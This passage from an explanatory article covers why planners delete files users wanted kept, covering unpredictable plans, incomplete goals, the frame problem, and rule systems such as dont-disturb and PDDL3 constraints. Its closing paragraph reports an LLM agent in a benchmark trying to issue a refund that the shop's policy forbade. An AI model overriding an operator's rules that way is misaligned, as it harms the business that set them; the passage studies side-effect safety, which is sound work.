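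One of Fukunaga's examples is a small grid with two openings next to the start, one to a corridor that leads to the goal and one to a dead end. Every open square has the same total, and the two openings also have the same estimated distance to the goal. One version of A\* breaks the remaining tie by choosing the square it found earlier, and another chooses the one it found later. The first version goes straight down the corridor and explores 10 squares, while the second explores the whole dead end first, for a total of 27 squares. Flipping the grid along its diagonal reverses the results. By Fukunaga's formulas, the two counts would be 204 and 10,406 on a larger grid of the same design.

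Only one path leads to the goal in this example, so how the tie is broken affects the search time but not the result. In the disk example, two paths lead to the goal, and how the tie is broken determines which file is lost. Search time can also affect the result if a planner keeps looking for better plans until its time runs out, as LAMA does. Such a planner may return a different plan on a slower computer.

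Small changes in the starting state can also change which plan comes out. The next table shows the one-step plans for the example disk with different amounts of data on it. The three files stay the same size, and the goal is still to get below 90 GB.

| Disk use at the start | One-step plans |
|---|---|
| 92 GB | delete *results*, delete *logs*, delete *video*, compress *logs* |
| 93 GB | delete *results*, delete *logs*, compress *logs* |
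| 94 or 95 GB | delete *results*, delete *logs* |
| 96 or 97 GB | delete *results* |
| 98 GB | none |

Suppose another program writes 1 GB just before the planner starts, raising disk use from 95 to 96 GB. Deleting *logs* now leaves exactly 90 GB, which is not below 90, so the only one-step plan is to delete *results*. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will delete that irreplaceable file, whatever the order of the file list. At 98 GB, the planner needs at least two steps and may again keep *results*, because deleting *logs* and *video* would be enough.

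### Predicting a planner by running it

The one dependable way to predict what a deterministic planner will do is to run a copy of it on the same problem. This takes as long as the planning itself, but it leaves the files unchanged, so the user can look at the plan before the agent carries it out. Language models often choose their words with some randomness, but even a planner that uses no randomness can produce a plan its user didn't expect.

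A trial run can predict the planner's choice only if it starts from the same facts as the real run, including the order of the file list if the planner uses that order to break ties. A test on Monday may not show what the planner will do on Tuesday, after other people have added and removed files.

Some facts may not be available in advance. Rodney, the UNIX softbot, could list a directory partway through a plan and use the files it found in the rest of the plan. Nobody could have predicted that plan without knowing what was in the directory, even with an exact copy of Rodney and unlimited computing power.

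### Better players and unknown moves

A planner's skill can also make its plans hard to foresee. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out exactly what a much cleverer character would do.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article from the explanatory website Arbital, applies this idea to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. The programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move, but they could still expect the program to win. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its moves and more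 sure that it will win.

Uncertainty about a planner's choice differs from uncertainty about a random event. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, such as 5% to each of 20 moves, and another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

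Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger cannot predict the turns but can confidently predict the destination, because the passenger knows that the friend wants to get there and is able to.

An observer can fail to predict the actions of even a very simple device if those actions depend on circumstances the observer doesn't know, as with Rodney and the unlisted directory. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat, arguing that there is nothing mysterious about being able to predict an outcome but not the actions that lead to it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The example shows that actions can be hard to predict without skill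 being involved, but it doesn't explain why Deep Blue's moves are hard to predict even for someone who can see the whole board.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess argument into a general proof about superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition, so no person can make such predictions.

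Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to predictions made "without machine aid", a qualification that Yampolskiy's proof omits. A person with a copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves by running the copy, without becoming any better at chess. The proof therefore at most rules out prediction by an unaided person.

The argument also rules out only consistent prediction, since even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict better than chance and claims only that they cannot predict every decision precisely. The article on Vingean uncertainty adds that the argument may fail in very simple, closed settings where people already know the best way to play. Noughts and crosses is one such setting, since no machine can play it better than a careful adult.

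For ordinary planners, the proof's main assumption is usually false. The planner in the disk example is not smarter than its user in any general sense. It may surprise the user because of a tie in the search, or because the user never thought of deleting *results*. Yampolskiy quotes a related point from Arbital that a program may be less capable than a person overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches options that people find hard to examine.

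Yampolskiy also quotes two sceptics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people who knew a superintelligence's values could predict a good deal about the world it would shape. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would at least exclude some possibilities. These objections concern broad outcomes, so they could both hold even if nobody can predict the individual steps.

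Yampolskiy's conclusion, that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, goes further than his argument supports. Engineers can often guarantee something about every plan a planner could produce without knowing which one it will produce. Soundness is one such guarantee. Another is that a planner whose model contains no delete action will never plan to delete a file. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a certain way. But the theorem does not prevent engineers from building a particular program that they can prove things about.

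The chess example can also make the predictable outcome sound more reassuring than it is. A chess player's supporters usually want only a win. In the disk example, even if we can confidently predict that the planner will get disk use below 90 GB, we may not know what will happen to *results*.

### Why unpredictable route finders seem harmless

Drivers often don't know which route a navigation program will choose, and this rarely worries them, as a reader points out in the comments on the blog post *Tools want to become agents*. Google Maps may find a better way to work than their usual one, and they welcome the surprise. Worrying about unexpected plans from other programs may therefore seem odd.

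Route finders are mostly harmless because every plan they choose between consists of driving along roads to the same place. They also measure the differences that most drivers care about, which are time, distance and tolls. If two routes are equally good on those points, most drivers don't mind which one they get.

The same comment also describes an exception. The quickest route may lead through a high-crime neighbourhood, and the program does not take crime into account. A driver who worries about crime therefore has a reason to check the route before setting off. Similarly, a route finder designed for cars may ignore low bridges, which the driver of a tall lorry needs to know about.

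A plan is also harder to foresee when the planner has more kinds of action available. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. A route finder can likewise send a driver down the wrong road but cannot sell the car. A softbot that can run dozens of UNIX commands has many more ways to affect things its user cares about.

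A user therefore needs to ask whether the plans that reach the goal differ in some important way that the goal does not measure. If they don't, there is little reason to predict which one will come out. On the example disk they do, because some of them destroy an irreplaceable file. Predicting the plan would not remove this problem, but it would give the user a chance to intervene. For example, with 96 GB on the disk, anyone who knows that the planner looks for the shortest plan can predict that it will delete *results*.

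## Why would a planner delete files its user wanted to keep?

The overfull disk example comes from a scenario that Weld and Etzioni made up in 1994. A user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source files of typeset papers, without backing them up to tape. In a companion scenario, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Both machines carry out their orders, but Weld and Etzioni conclude that "not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good", and that sometimes an agent would do better not to satisfy the order at all.

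### A goal tests only the final state

Facts outside the goal play no part when a planner tests whether a sequence of actions is a plan. Consider two plans for the example disk:

- Delete *results*. Disk use falls to 87 GB.
- Archive *results* to tape, then delete it from the disk. Disk use falls to 87 GB.

The two final states differ only in whether *results* is on tape. Without that copy, the user loses work. But the goal is just to get disk use below 90 GB, so both plans satisfy it equally well.

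Deleting *results* takes one step. Archiving it first takes two, as does compressing *logs* and deleting *video*. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will therefore reject both of these careful plans. The only harmless plan as short as deleting *results* is to delete *logs*.

A search for the shortest plan also leaves out other precautions, such as making a backup or asking the user a question, because they add steps without bringing the goal any closer. A backward search never even generates the step of archiving *results*.

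Giving the actions different costs solves only part of this. If deleting *results* costs 10 and every other action costs 1, the planner will delete *logs* instead, for a total of 1. But archiving *results* and then deleting it costs 11, which is still more than deleting it without a backup. Archiving first will always cost more, as long as archiving costs something, because that plan includes the same deletion plus an extra step. To give the safer plan the lower cost, someone would have to anticipate the danger and make the cost of deleting a file depend on whether it is already on tape.

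Etzioni and Weld point out that a sound planner is not enough for safety, because many plans may reach the same goal with different side effects. Completeness can make things worse, because a complete planner will find a harmful plan if that is the only one that reaches the goal. They thought the greatest danger lay in the softbot's ability to plan, and they compared the softbot to a table saw, which needs more safety features than a weaker tool does.

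### Finding a fact or making it true

In the disk scenario, the agent does what the user asked but destroys something in the process. A planner can also misread the request. Rodney, the UNIX softbot, could have responded to a request to find the file named *core-dump* by renaming the user's paper *core-dump*.

A planner can delete files its user wanted to keep because a plain STRIPS goal does not distinguish between discovering that a fact is already true, for example by listing a directory, and making it true, for example by renaming a file. Etzioni and colleagues state the general rule that when a description is meant to pick out a particular object, it is a mistake to change the world so that another object fits it.

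The same mistake could occur with many everyday requests. Etzioni and Weld describe a user who wants to print a file on any free printer in the building. Their softbot checks one printer after another until it finds a free one. If its action model also let it cancel other people's print jobs, a planner that ignored the difference between finding a free printer and making one free could cancel someone's job to get a printer.

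### Three places where something can be missing

In both cases, the user cares about something that the planner does not take into account. It may be missing from the goal, from the action model, or from the *vocabulary*, the set of fluents that the goal and the model can use. On the example disk, the three kinds of omission look like this:

| What is missing | Example | Does the model predict the loss? | Would a longer goal help? |
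|---|---|---|---|
| A fact in the goal | The goal does not require a copy of *results* to survive | yes | yes |
| An effect in the action model | Deleting *video* breaks a colleague's web page, but the description of deleting does not list this | no | no |
| A fluent in the vocabulary | No fluent records whether a file is irreplaceable | no | only indirectly, by naming each such file |

In the web page example, suppose the user adds "the web page works" to the goal. According to the action model, the page still works after the deletion, so the planner can choose to delete *video* even though doing so breaks the real page.

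A planner's vocabulary normally has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* explains that people formalising a planning problem usually pick a fairly small set of fluents for the features they consider important, much as a statistician picks variables, and that there seems to be no systematic account of how to choose them. A set that is good enough for finding plans may leave out most of the things those plans can damage.

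### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

Researchers have known since the early days of AI that it is hard to describe actions completely. *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in artificial intelligence* (Lee, Tannock and Sims Williams, 1993) sets out three basic problems: specifying what an action leaves unchanged, everything it changes, and everything it requires.

The *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969, is the problem of representing what an action does not change without writing a separate statement for every unchanged fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Two rules describe these actions: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Together they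 imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour. Ruling out every such possibility takes almost *M* × *N* extra rules for *M* actions and *N* properties, or nearly 40,000 for forty commands and a thousand properties.

STRIPS avoids these rules by assuming that unlisted facts stay the same. Other researchers wanted to express this assumption as a general rule of logic, that things stay the same unless there is a reason for them to change, but this was surprisingly difficult. In a famous test case, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a turkey. The obvious conclusion is that the turkey dies, which is one exception to the rule. But if the gun unloads itself during the wait and the turkey survives, that is also just one exception. A simple version of the rule gives no reason to prefer one outcome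 over the other. Researchers have since found versions that work, and the technical problem is more or less solved, according to the encyclopedia's article on the frame problem.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, note that the frame problem is related to the problem of side effects. When a classical planner predicts the result of an action, it assumes that any fact not listed as changing stays the same. One connection is that people make a similar assumption when they give instructions. Someone who asks for more disk space expects everything else to stay as it was unless the job requires a change. The planner does not treat keeping other facts unchanged as a goal when it chooses a plan, so solving the frame problem does not protect the file *results*. The planner correctly predicts that deleting the file will remove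 it and leave the others alone, but does not count the loss against the plan.

The *ramification problem* is how to represent the indirect effects of an action. When a person walks into a room, for example, their shirt enters the room too. Indirect effects can depend on the circumstances. If a suitcase has two locks, opening one opens the suitcase only if the other is already open.

Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem by requiring each action description to list every change the action causes. For example, if a robot lifts one block off another, the description must say that the lower block now has nothing on top of it, even though this follows from the move. If the person writing the description forgets such an effect, the action model will be incomplete.

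Many programs save time by updating only the facts that an action obviously changes. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot making tea takes a cup out of a cupboard and records the cup's new position, but ignores a spoon that may be in the cup because its goal does not involve a spoon. This makes sense for making tea, but the robot's records may now show the spoon in the wrong place.

The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to work. McCarthy's example was turning the ignition key to start a car, which can fail for many reasons. Lee and colleagues give the example of an aircraft, which many things could prevent from taking off.

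A missing precondition usually just makes an action fail, but the failure can lead to data loss if later steps depend on that action. Suppose the agent plans to archive *results* and then delete it, but its description of archiving omits the requirement that the tape have room. If the tape is full and the agent does not notice that archiving failed, it will delete the only copy.

Lee and colleagues thought the ramification and qualification problems were less troublesome in practice than they seemed, because people can usually solve a problem by knowing only its immediate surroundings. For example, ground engineers looking for the fault that keeps an aircraft from taking off do not need to worry about a blocked runway. Focusing this narrowly is reasonable for reaching a goal, but it offers little protection against side effects, which may occur well outside the part of the world the goal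 concerns.

These problems also affect programs that use no hand-written action descriptions. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a method in which a language model works out how each action changes the state, and it relates the models' errors to these problems. The models sometimes changed objects that an action should not affect (the frame problem), missed indirect effects (the ramification problem), or added false preconditions that ruled out possible actions (the qualification problem).

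### Six routes to an incomplete goal

Even when the action model is good, people may write goals that leave out things they care about. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) describes six situations where this can happen. All but the first two examples here adapt the paper's points to the disk.

1. **The person does not think of the side effect.** Someone who tells a robot to cross a room may not consider that it could drive into a vase, so the goal does not mention vases.
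2. **The person misunderstands what a fluent means.** A program may have learned a fluent called "small" from data, and the person may not know how small an object has to be to count.
3. **The person does not know that a fluent exists.** The model may record which files other people are using, but a user who doesn't know this cannot put it in the goal.
4. **The vocabulary has no suitable fluent.** The user knows that *results* is irreplaceable, but the model has no way to represent that directly.
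5. **The model wrongly shows the side effect to be impossible.** If the model says that a deleted file can always be recovered, the user may see no need to protect it.
6. **The person expects common sense.** A user may assume that any competent assistant would know not to delete irreplaceable work.

In the first, second, third and sixth situations, the model may contain everything needed for a better goal, so only the goal is incomplete. In the fourth, the vocabulary is incomplete, and in the fifth, the action model is wrong. Even a user who thought to protect the file might lose it in the fifth situation, because the planner would rely on the same false prediction.

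Klassen and colleagues argue that these omissions used to be less likely because the same people often wrote the model and the goal together. Someone describing what happens when a robot hits a vase has to think about vases. When a program learns the model from data, the person who writes the goal may know much less about what the model contains. They also expect more untrained people to set goals for planners, perhaps in ordinary language, which would make the sixth situation more common.

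Klassen and colleagues support this argument with examples rather than measurements, so it does not establish how often each situation occurs. Planning competitions cannot show how often they occur either because, as Klassen and colleagues point out, the standard problems treat the goal as a complete statement of what people want. A planner can therefore do very well in a competition without anyone learning what it would do with an incomplete goal.

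### Would a careful user write a better goal?

On the example disk, the user could protect *results* by adding "*results* is on disk" to the goal. No plan that leaves the file deleted would then pass the test, but the planner could still delete *logs*, or compress *logs* and delete *video*. The longer goal also excludes the sensible plan of archiving *results* and then deleting it. To allow that, the user would have to ask for the file to be on disk *or* on tape, which a plain STRIPS goal cannot express, although richer goal languages can.

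Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give a precise test for whether a goal is good enough. Let *G* be the goal that the user states and *G*\* the goal that the user really has. The stated goal is *misaligned* if there is some sequence of actions π for which

result(π) ⊇ *G* but result(π) ⊉ *G*\*

where result(π) is the state that π leads to in the agent's own model. In other words, at least one plan satisfies the stated goal but not the real one. A single bad plan is enough, even if the planner would happen to choose a good one. "Disk use below 90 GB" fails this test because deleting *results* satisfies it.

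To pass the test, the user must exclude every bad plan, including those nobody has thought of. This is easy with three files and a complete table of short plans, but much harder with thousands of files and dozens of commands. Krakovna and colleagues accept that listing unwanted changes can be enough for an agent that works in a narrow range of settings, but they doubt it will work in more varied ones because it takes so much human effort.

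A user can't avoid the list by asking for everything else to stay the same, because no plan for the example disk can satisfy that request. The agent has to delete or compress something to free any space. It can't even keep all three files on the disk, since compressing *logs* only brings disk use down to 91 GB. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that should avoid breaking a vase on its way across a room but has to break eggs to make an omelette. The user would have to say which changes are acceptable, and for the disk that means doing part of the planning.

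### Things that users cannot imagine going otherwise

Stating a goal more carefully does not necessarily help with things the user takes for granted. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a person who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of a cupboard, but the person wanted good ones. The person might remember to mention quality next time, but they would never think to specify water, because they cannot imagine making tea any other way. For the same reason, they would say yes if the robot asked whether the stated goal was all they needed, so asking would not help.

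*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. The tourist wants to see both, but sees no need to ask because every route they can imagine passes them. The agent knows about the metro and plans a route underground.

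The paper calls a state that every successful route must pass through a *bottleneck*. Trouble arises when the user's model of the world has a bottleneck that the agent's model lacks. For example, someone used to a desktop computer may think that every deleted file goes to a recycle bin first, and so may not ask for deleted files to be recoverable. But the standard UNIX command for deleting files doesn't use a recycle bin.

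People are better at recognising what they want than at listing it in advance. If the robot asked, "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?", the person could easily answer. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore wrote a program that asks about one fact at a time. It starts from a plan that the user believes would work, infers the final state the user expects from it, and looks for a plan that produces that whole state. If it finds one, it asks nothing, because the real goal must be part of what the user expected. Otherwise it asks which of the expected facts matter.

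They tested the program on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. For each problem, they removed a fact from the goal and introduced errors into the user's beliefs about the actions. In 13 of the problems, the program found a suitable plan without asking any questions. In one of the others, it asked an average of about 29 questions out of a possible 55. The program had access to exactly what the simulated user wrongly believed, which a real agent would have to find out or guess.

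Even a user who never forgets anything can run into trouble if their beliefs differ from the planner's. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) considers agents that maximise a reward function, a numerical score for how well they are doing, rather than pursue a fixed goal. It proves that for some pairs of models, one held by the person and one by the robot, no single reward function produces the behaviour the person expects in both. In the proof's example, the person is mistaken about which button leads to the goal. A reward function that seems right to the person makes the robot press the wrong button, and any reward function that gets the robot to the goal seems wrong to the person. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, so it does not rule out a good reward function for most tasks. In these cases, more careful wording will not help, and the person needs to learn more about the robot.

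Etzioni and Weld wanted their softbot to treat a request as a hint about what the user wanted, since they did not expect users to write complete goals. Their example is "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". A human assistant could handle this easily, even though the request does not specify which Mitchell, which memos, how to send them, or what to do if they are confidential. The softbot could look up every Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and ask the user to choose if there was more than one. It also had to weigh the effort of searching for an answer against the annoyance of asking the user too many questions.

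This helped the softbot identify which person or document the user meant, but not which other files the user wanted to keep. To protect those files, Weld and Etzioni proposed rules that would apply to every request, such as never deleting a file without a backup, but in 1994 they had not yet built them into the softbot.

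## Can the user write down what must not be done?

A user who wants to keep the file *results* can give the planner a rule as well as a goal. The goal describes how things should be at the end, and the rule limits what may happen along the way. The planner can then reject a plan that breaks the rule, even if it would reach the goal.

### Three labels for a softbot's goals

Rodney, the UNIX softbot, had a simple version of this. Etzioni and colleagues marked each goal or precondition with one of three labels:

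- *Satisfy* lets the planner make the fact true by any means, or just observe that it is already true.
- *Find-out* requires the planner to learn whether the fact is true without changing it.
- *Hands-off* forbids the plan to change the fact at all.

Their description of *wc*, the UNIX command that counts the words in a file, uses two of these labels. It marks the file's name as something to find out, so Rodney cannot rename another file to fit the request. But it marks "the file is readable" as something to satisfy, so Rodney may change the file's permissions to count its words.

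A *hands-off* rule covering every file would stop Rodney from deleting anything. On the example disk, this would protect *results* but leave the planner without a plan, because compressing *logs* does not free enough space by itself. The user probably doesn't mind losing the disk copy of a file that is also on tape, but the rule makes no exception for such files.

### Rules with exceptions

Weld and Etzioni proposed a more flexible kind of rule, which they called *dont-disturb*. The user writes a logical sentence C, and the agent must not make it false. A sequence of *n* actions obeys dont-disturb(C) if, for every step *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution θ,

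if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Here W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after action *j*. The substitution θ replaces the variables in C with particular objects, and ⊨ means that the description on the left makes the sentence on the right true. So if C is true of a certain file at the start, it must still be true of that file after every action.

For the example disk, the rule "never delete a file that is not on tape" becomes

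dont-disturb(on-disk(*f*) ∨ on-tape(*f*))

where ∨ means "or" and *f* stands for any file. Every file that is on the disk or on tape at the start must remain in at least one of the two places.

An agent that does nothing obeys every rule of this kind, because whatever was true at the start stays true. The rules therefore can't contradict each other, although they may rule out every plan that reaches the goal. Rules that simply require something to be true can contradict each other. For example, "everyone can read every file" and "nobody else can read my diary" cannot both hold. No program can detect every such conflict.

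The drawback is that the agent doesn't have to fix anything that was already wrong. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a rule requires all of Gore's files to be protected from reading. If one is already readable when the agent starts, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not make any others readable.

Weld and Etzioni even allow a rule that looks self-contradictory, dont-disturb(P(*x*) ∧ ¬P(*x*)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They interpret it as an order to leave every instance of P as it is. This interpretation fits the formal definition if each half counts as a separate rule, because whichever half is true at the start must then stay true. If the sentence is taken as a whole, the rule protects nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start.

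### Checking each step before adding it

A partial-order planner already checks whether a new step would undo something that another step needs. Weld and Etzioni extended this check to the user's rules. Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each rule. A function called *violation* returns the condition under which the effect would break the rule. For example, if the rule is P ∨ Q and the effect makes P false, it returns ¬Q, because the rule is broken only if Q is also false.

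Suppose the planner is considering deleting *results*. The deletion makes "*results* is on disk" false, so it will break the rule if *results* is not on tape. The planner can respond in four ways:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can ignore the problem. For example, a plan may delete a temporary file that it created itself, because that file did not exist at the start either.
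2. **Confront.** Some effects happen only under certain conditions. The UNIX command for moving a file, for instance, can overwrite another file that already has the new name. The planner may keep such a step if it adds a subgoal that prevents the condition, in this case that no other file has that name.
3. **Evade.** The planner adds a subgoal that keeps the rule true in spite of the effect, such as having a copy of the file on tape.
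4. **Refuse.** The planner leaves the action out and backtracks to look for another way.

Disavowing doesn't work for *results* because the file was on the disk at the start. Confronting doesn't work either, because deleting a file always removes it. The planner must therefore evade or refuse. To evade, it must ensure that *results* is on tape after the deletion. Deleting the disk copy does not affect the tape, so the file must be on tape beforehand, and the planner adds a step to archive it. Without the rule, a backward search would never have considered this step.

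Of the twelve plans of one or two steps that reach the goal on the example disk, four obey the rule:

- compress *logs*, then delete *video*
- delete *video*, then compress *logs*
- archive *results*, then delete it
- archive *logs*, then delete it

The other eight delete *results* or *logs* without a tape copy. The rule also helps when disk use starts at 96 GB. The shortest plan in that case used to be deleting *results*, but the planner now has to archive that file first or free the space by compressing *logs* and deleting *video*.

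The rule is too strict, since it also forbids deleting *logs* without a backup, which would do no harm. The user could exempt *logs* by name, but would have to think of it.

Each call to *violation* takes time O(*ec*), where *e* is the number of facts the action changes and *c* is the number of facts in the rule, once the rule is in a standard logical form. Deleting a file changes two facts ("on disk" and "off disk"), and the tape rule mentions two, so the planner needs about four comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict: refusing an action can speed up planning by leaving fewer options to explore, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop.

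### When rules and orders conflict

If the planner cannot reach the goal without breaking a *dont-disturb* rule, it should refuse the request. For example, if the softbot can free enough disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should leave the disk too full. Weld and Etzioni took the idea of ranking safety above obedience from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to harm people and whose Second Law requires it to obey them unless that would break the First.

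Many rules are less serious. A user may want the agent to close drawers or recompress files when it has finished, but not mind if they are open or uncompressed in the meantime. Weld and Etzioni called this kind of rule *restore*. A plan for goal G obeys restore(C) if, for every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

where Wₙ describes the world at the end of the plan. Whatever was true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires it to be false. Here the user's order comes first. If the only way to carry out a command leaves one file uncompressed, the agent should go ahead, because Weld and Etzioni assumed that a direct order outweighs a general wish for tidiness.

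Their planner handles tidiness in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring the *restore* rules. It then works out what the plan's steps disturb and adds a clean-up goal for each disturbance. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when someone wipes a kitchen counter and gets crumbs on the floor, so the planner also checks the steps it has added. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

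Suppose the user of the example disk adds the rule restore(on-disk(*f*)), and the planner has chosen to compress *logs* and delete *video*. The clean-up goal is to have *video* back on the disk, but retrieving it would raise disk use to 91 GB, so the planner drops the clean-up goal and keeps the plan. The planning method allows this even though the plan breaks the *restore* rule as defined, since the user's goal doesn't require *video* in particular to be off the disk.

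The method can also miss a tidy plan that exists. Suppose archiving is impossible because the tape is full, and the user has asked only for tidiness, with the rule restore(on-disk(*f*) ∨ on-tape(*f*)). In the first phase, the planner may choose to delete *results*. Nothing can bring the file back, so the second phase fails. Compressing *logs* and deleting *video* would have obeyed the rule, but the planner doesn't reconsider its first choice. Letting it reconsider would solve the problem, but it might then have to search every possible way of reaching the goal.

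Weld and Etzioni reported that this problem did not come up in the cases they studied. A softbot could easily uncompress old mail files, search them for a message and compress them again. They suggested that tidying is usually easy because most everyday actions can be undone and clean-up tasks rarely interfere with each other. Deleting a file that has no backup is an exception, and a *dont-disturb* rule is more suitable for actions like that.

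Weld and Etzioni also considered thrift and vigilance. A thrifty agent would use as little as possible of a valuable resource, but it might have to examine every plan to find the one that used the least. A vigilant agent would stop people from harming themselves, much as a computer asks whether the user really wants to delete all their files. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent that tidied up after other people could also start tidying while they were still working.

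Etzioni and Weld called their safety ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented" in the softbot article they published the same year. They had shown how a planner could follow such rules but had not tested how well the rules protected users' files.

### Rules about the whole course of a plan

Weld and Etzioni kept their rules simple partly because more general logics of time seemed too slow for planning. Later planners could handle more. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the standard planning language so that users could restrict the whole series of states a plan passes through. These are some of the main constraints, with examples for the overfull disk:

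| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | *results* is always on disk or on tape |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | *results* is on tape at some point |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | *video* does not leave the disk twice |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ is ever true, ψ was true earlier | *results* has been on tape before it leaves the disk |
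| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | if *video* leaves the disk, it comes back |

A user can put such constraints in the description of a single problem or in the general description of the domain. Gerevini and Long suggested using the domain description for safety conditions and legal requirements, which every plan should respect even though nothing physically prevents an agent from breaking them.

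The *always* constraint resembles *dont-disturb* but behaves differently when the condition is already violated at the start. If one of Gore's files is readable at the start, a rule that all of them must always be protected is already broken, and no plan can satisfy it. A *dont-disturb* rule would let the agent proceed.

PDDL3 also has soft constraints, which a plan may break for a penalty. The user gives each one a weight, and the planner tries to keep the total penalty low. The total can depend on small details in how the user words a constraint. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, every tourist should visit Paris. If ten tourists miss Paris, that counts as one violation or ten, depending on where the user puts the words "for every tourist". A soft rule about backups could likewise give the same penalty for losing one file as for losing a hundred.

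These constraints describe states rather than actions, so the user has to restate "never run the delete command" as a rule about what deleting does. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* proposes a way to restrict actions directly, for example by requiring a truck to refuel before it drives.

An ordinary planner can obey PDDL3 constraints if the action model is rewritten first. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) describes a program, TCORE, that does this. For each action, TCORE works out by regression when the action would break a constraint, and adds a precondition to prevent it. If *results* must always be on disk or on tape, the action that deletes *results* gains the precondition that the file is on tape. To track constraints about the past, TCORE adds facts such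 as "*results* has been on tape" and updates them as the plan proceeds.

An ordinary planner using TCORE solved 311 of 416 test problems within half an hour each. The next best method solved 235, but did much better than TCORE on one of the five kinds of problem.

### States from which every route breaks the rule

A plan can go wrong before it breaks any rule. Suppose a truck may cross the north bridge or the south bridge, but not both. It has crossed the north bridge, and the only remaining road to its destination goes over the south one. The truck has not broken the rule yet, but it can no longer reach its destination without doing so.

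*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to recognise such situations early. An *avoid condition* is a formula that must be false in every state of the plan. Two simple ways to enforce it are to add the formula's negation to the preconditions of every action, or to run a normal forward search and discard any state in which the formula is true. The paper adds programs that predict when a state has no acceptable way forward. Some of these look for *traps*, which are sets of states that contain no goal state and that the agent cannot leave without making the avoid condition true.

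| Method | Solvable problems solved (of 573) | Unsolvable problems proved unsolvable (of 290) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra preconditions | 43 | 37 |
| Discarding forbidden states | 271 | 83 |
| Discarding forbidden states, with the best trap method | 279 | 139 |

Adding extra preconditions worked badly because the formulas became enormous when the planner converted them into the form it needed. TCORE also adds preconditions, but it gives each action only the part of a rule that the action can affect.

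Predicting when breaking the rule had become unavoidable hardly increased the number of solvable problems solved. In three of the ten kinds of solvable problem, there was nothing to predict, because breaking the rule was never unavoidable until it had already happened. Prediction helped far more when no acceptable plan existed. This matters for safety because an agent that should refuse a request has to find out that no acceptable plan can meet it.

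### Enforcing rules on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. It might use them to look up an order, refund a customer or delete a file. The easiest way to give the agent a rule is to write it in the instructions, but the model may not follow it.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The shop's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, tried to make that refund.

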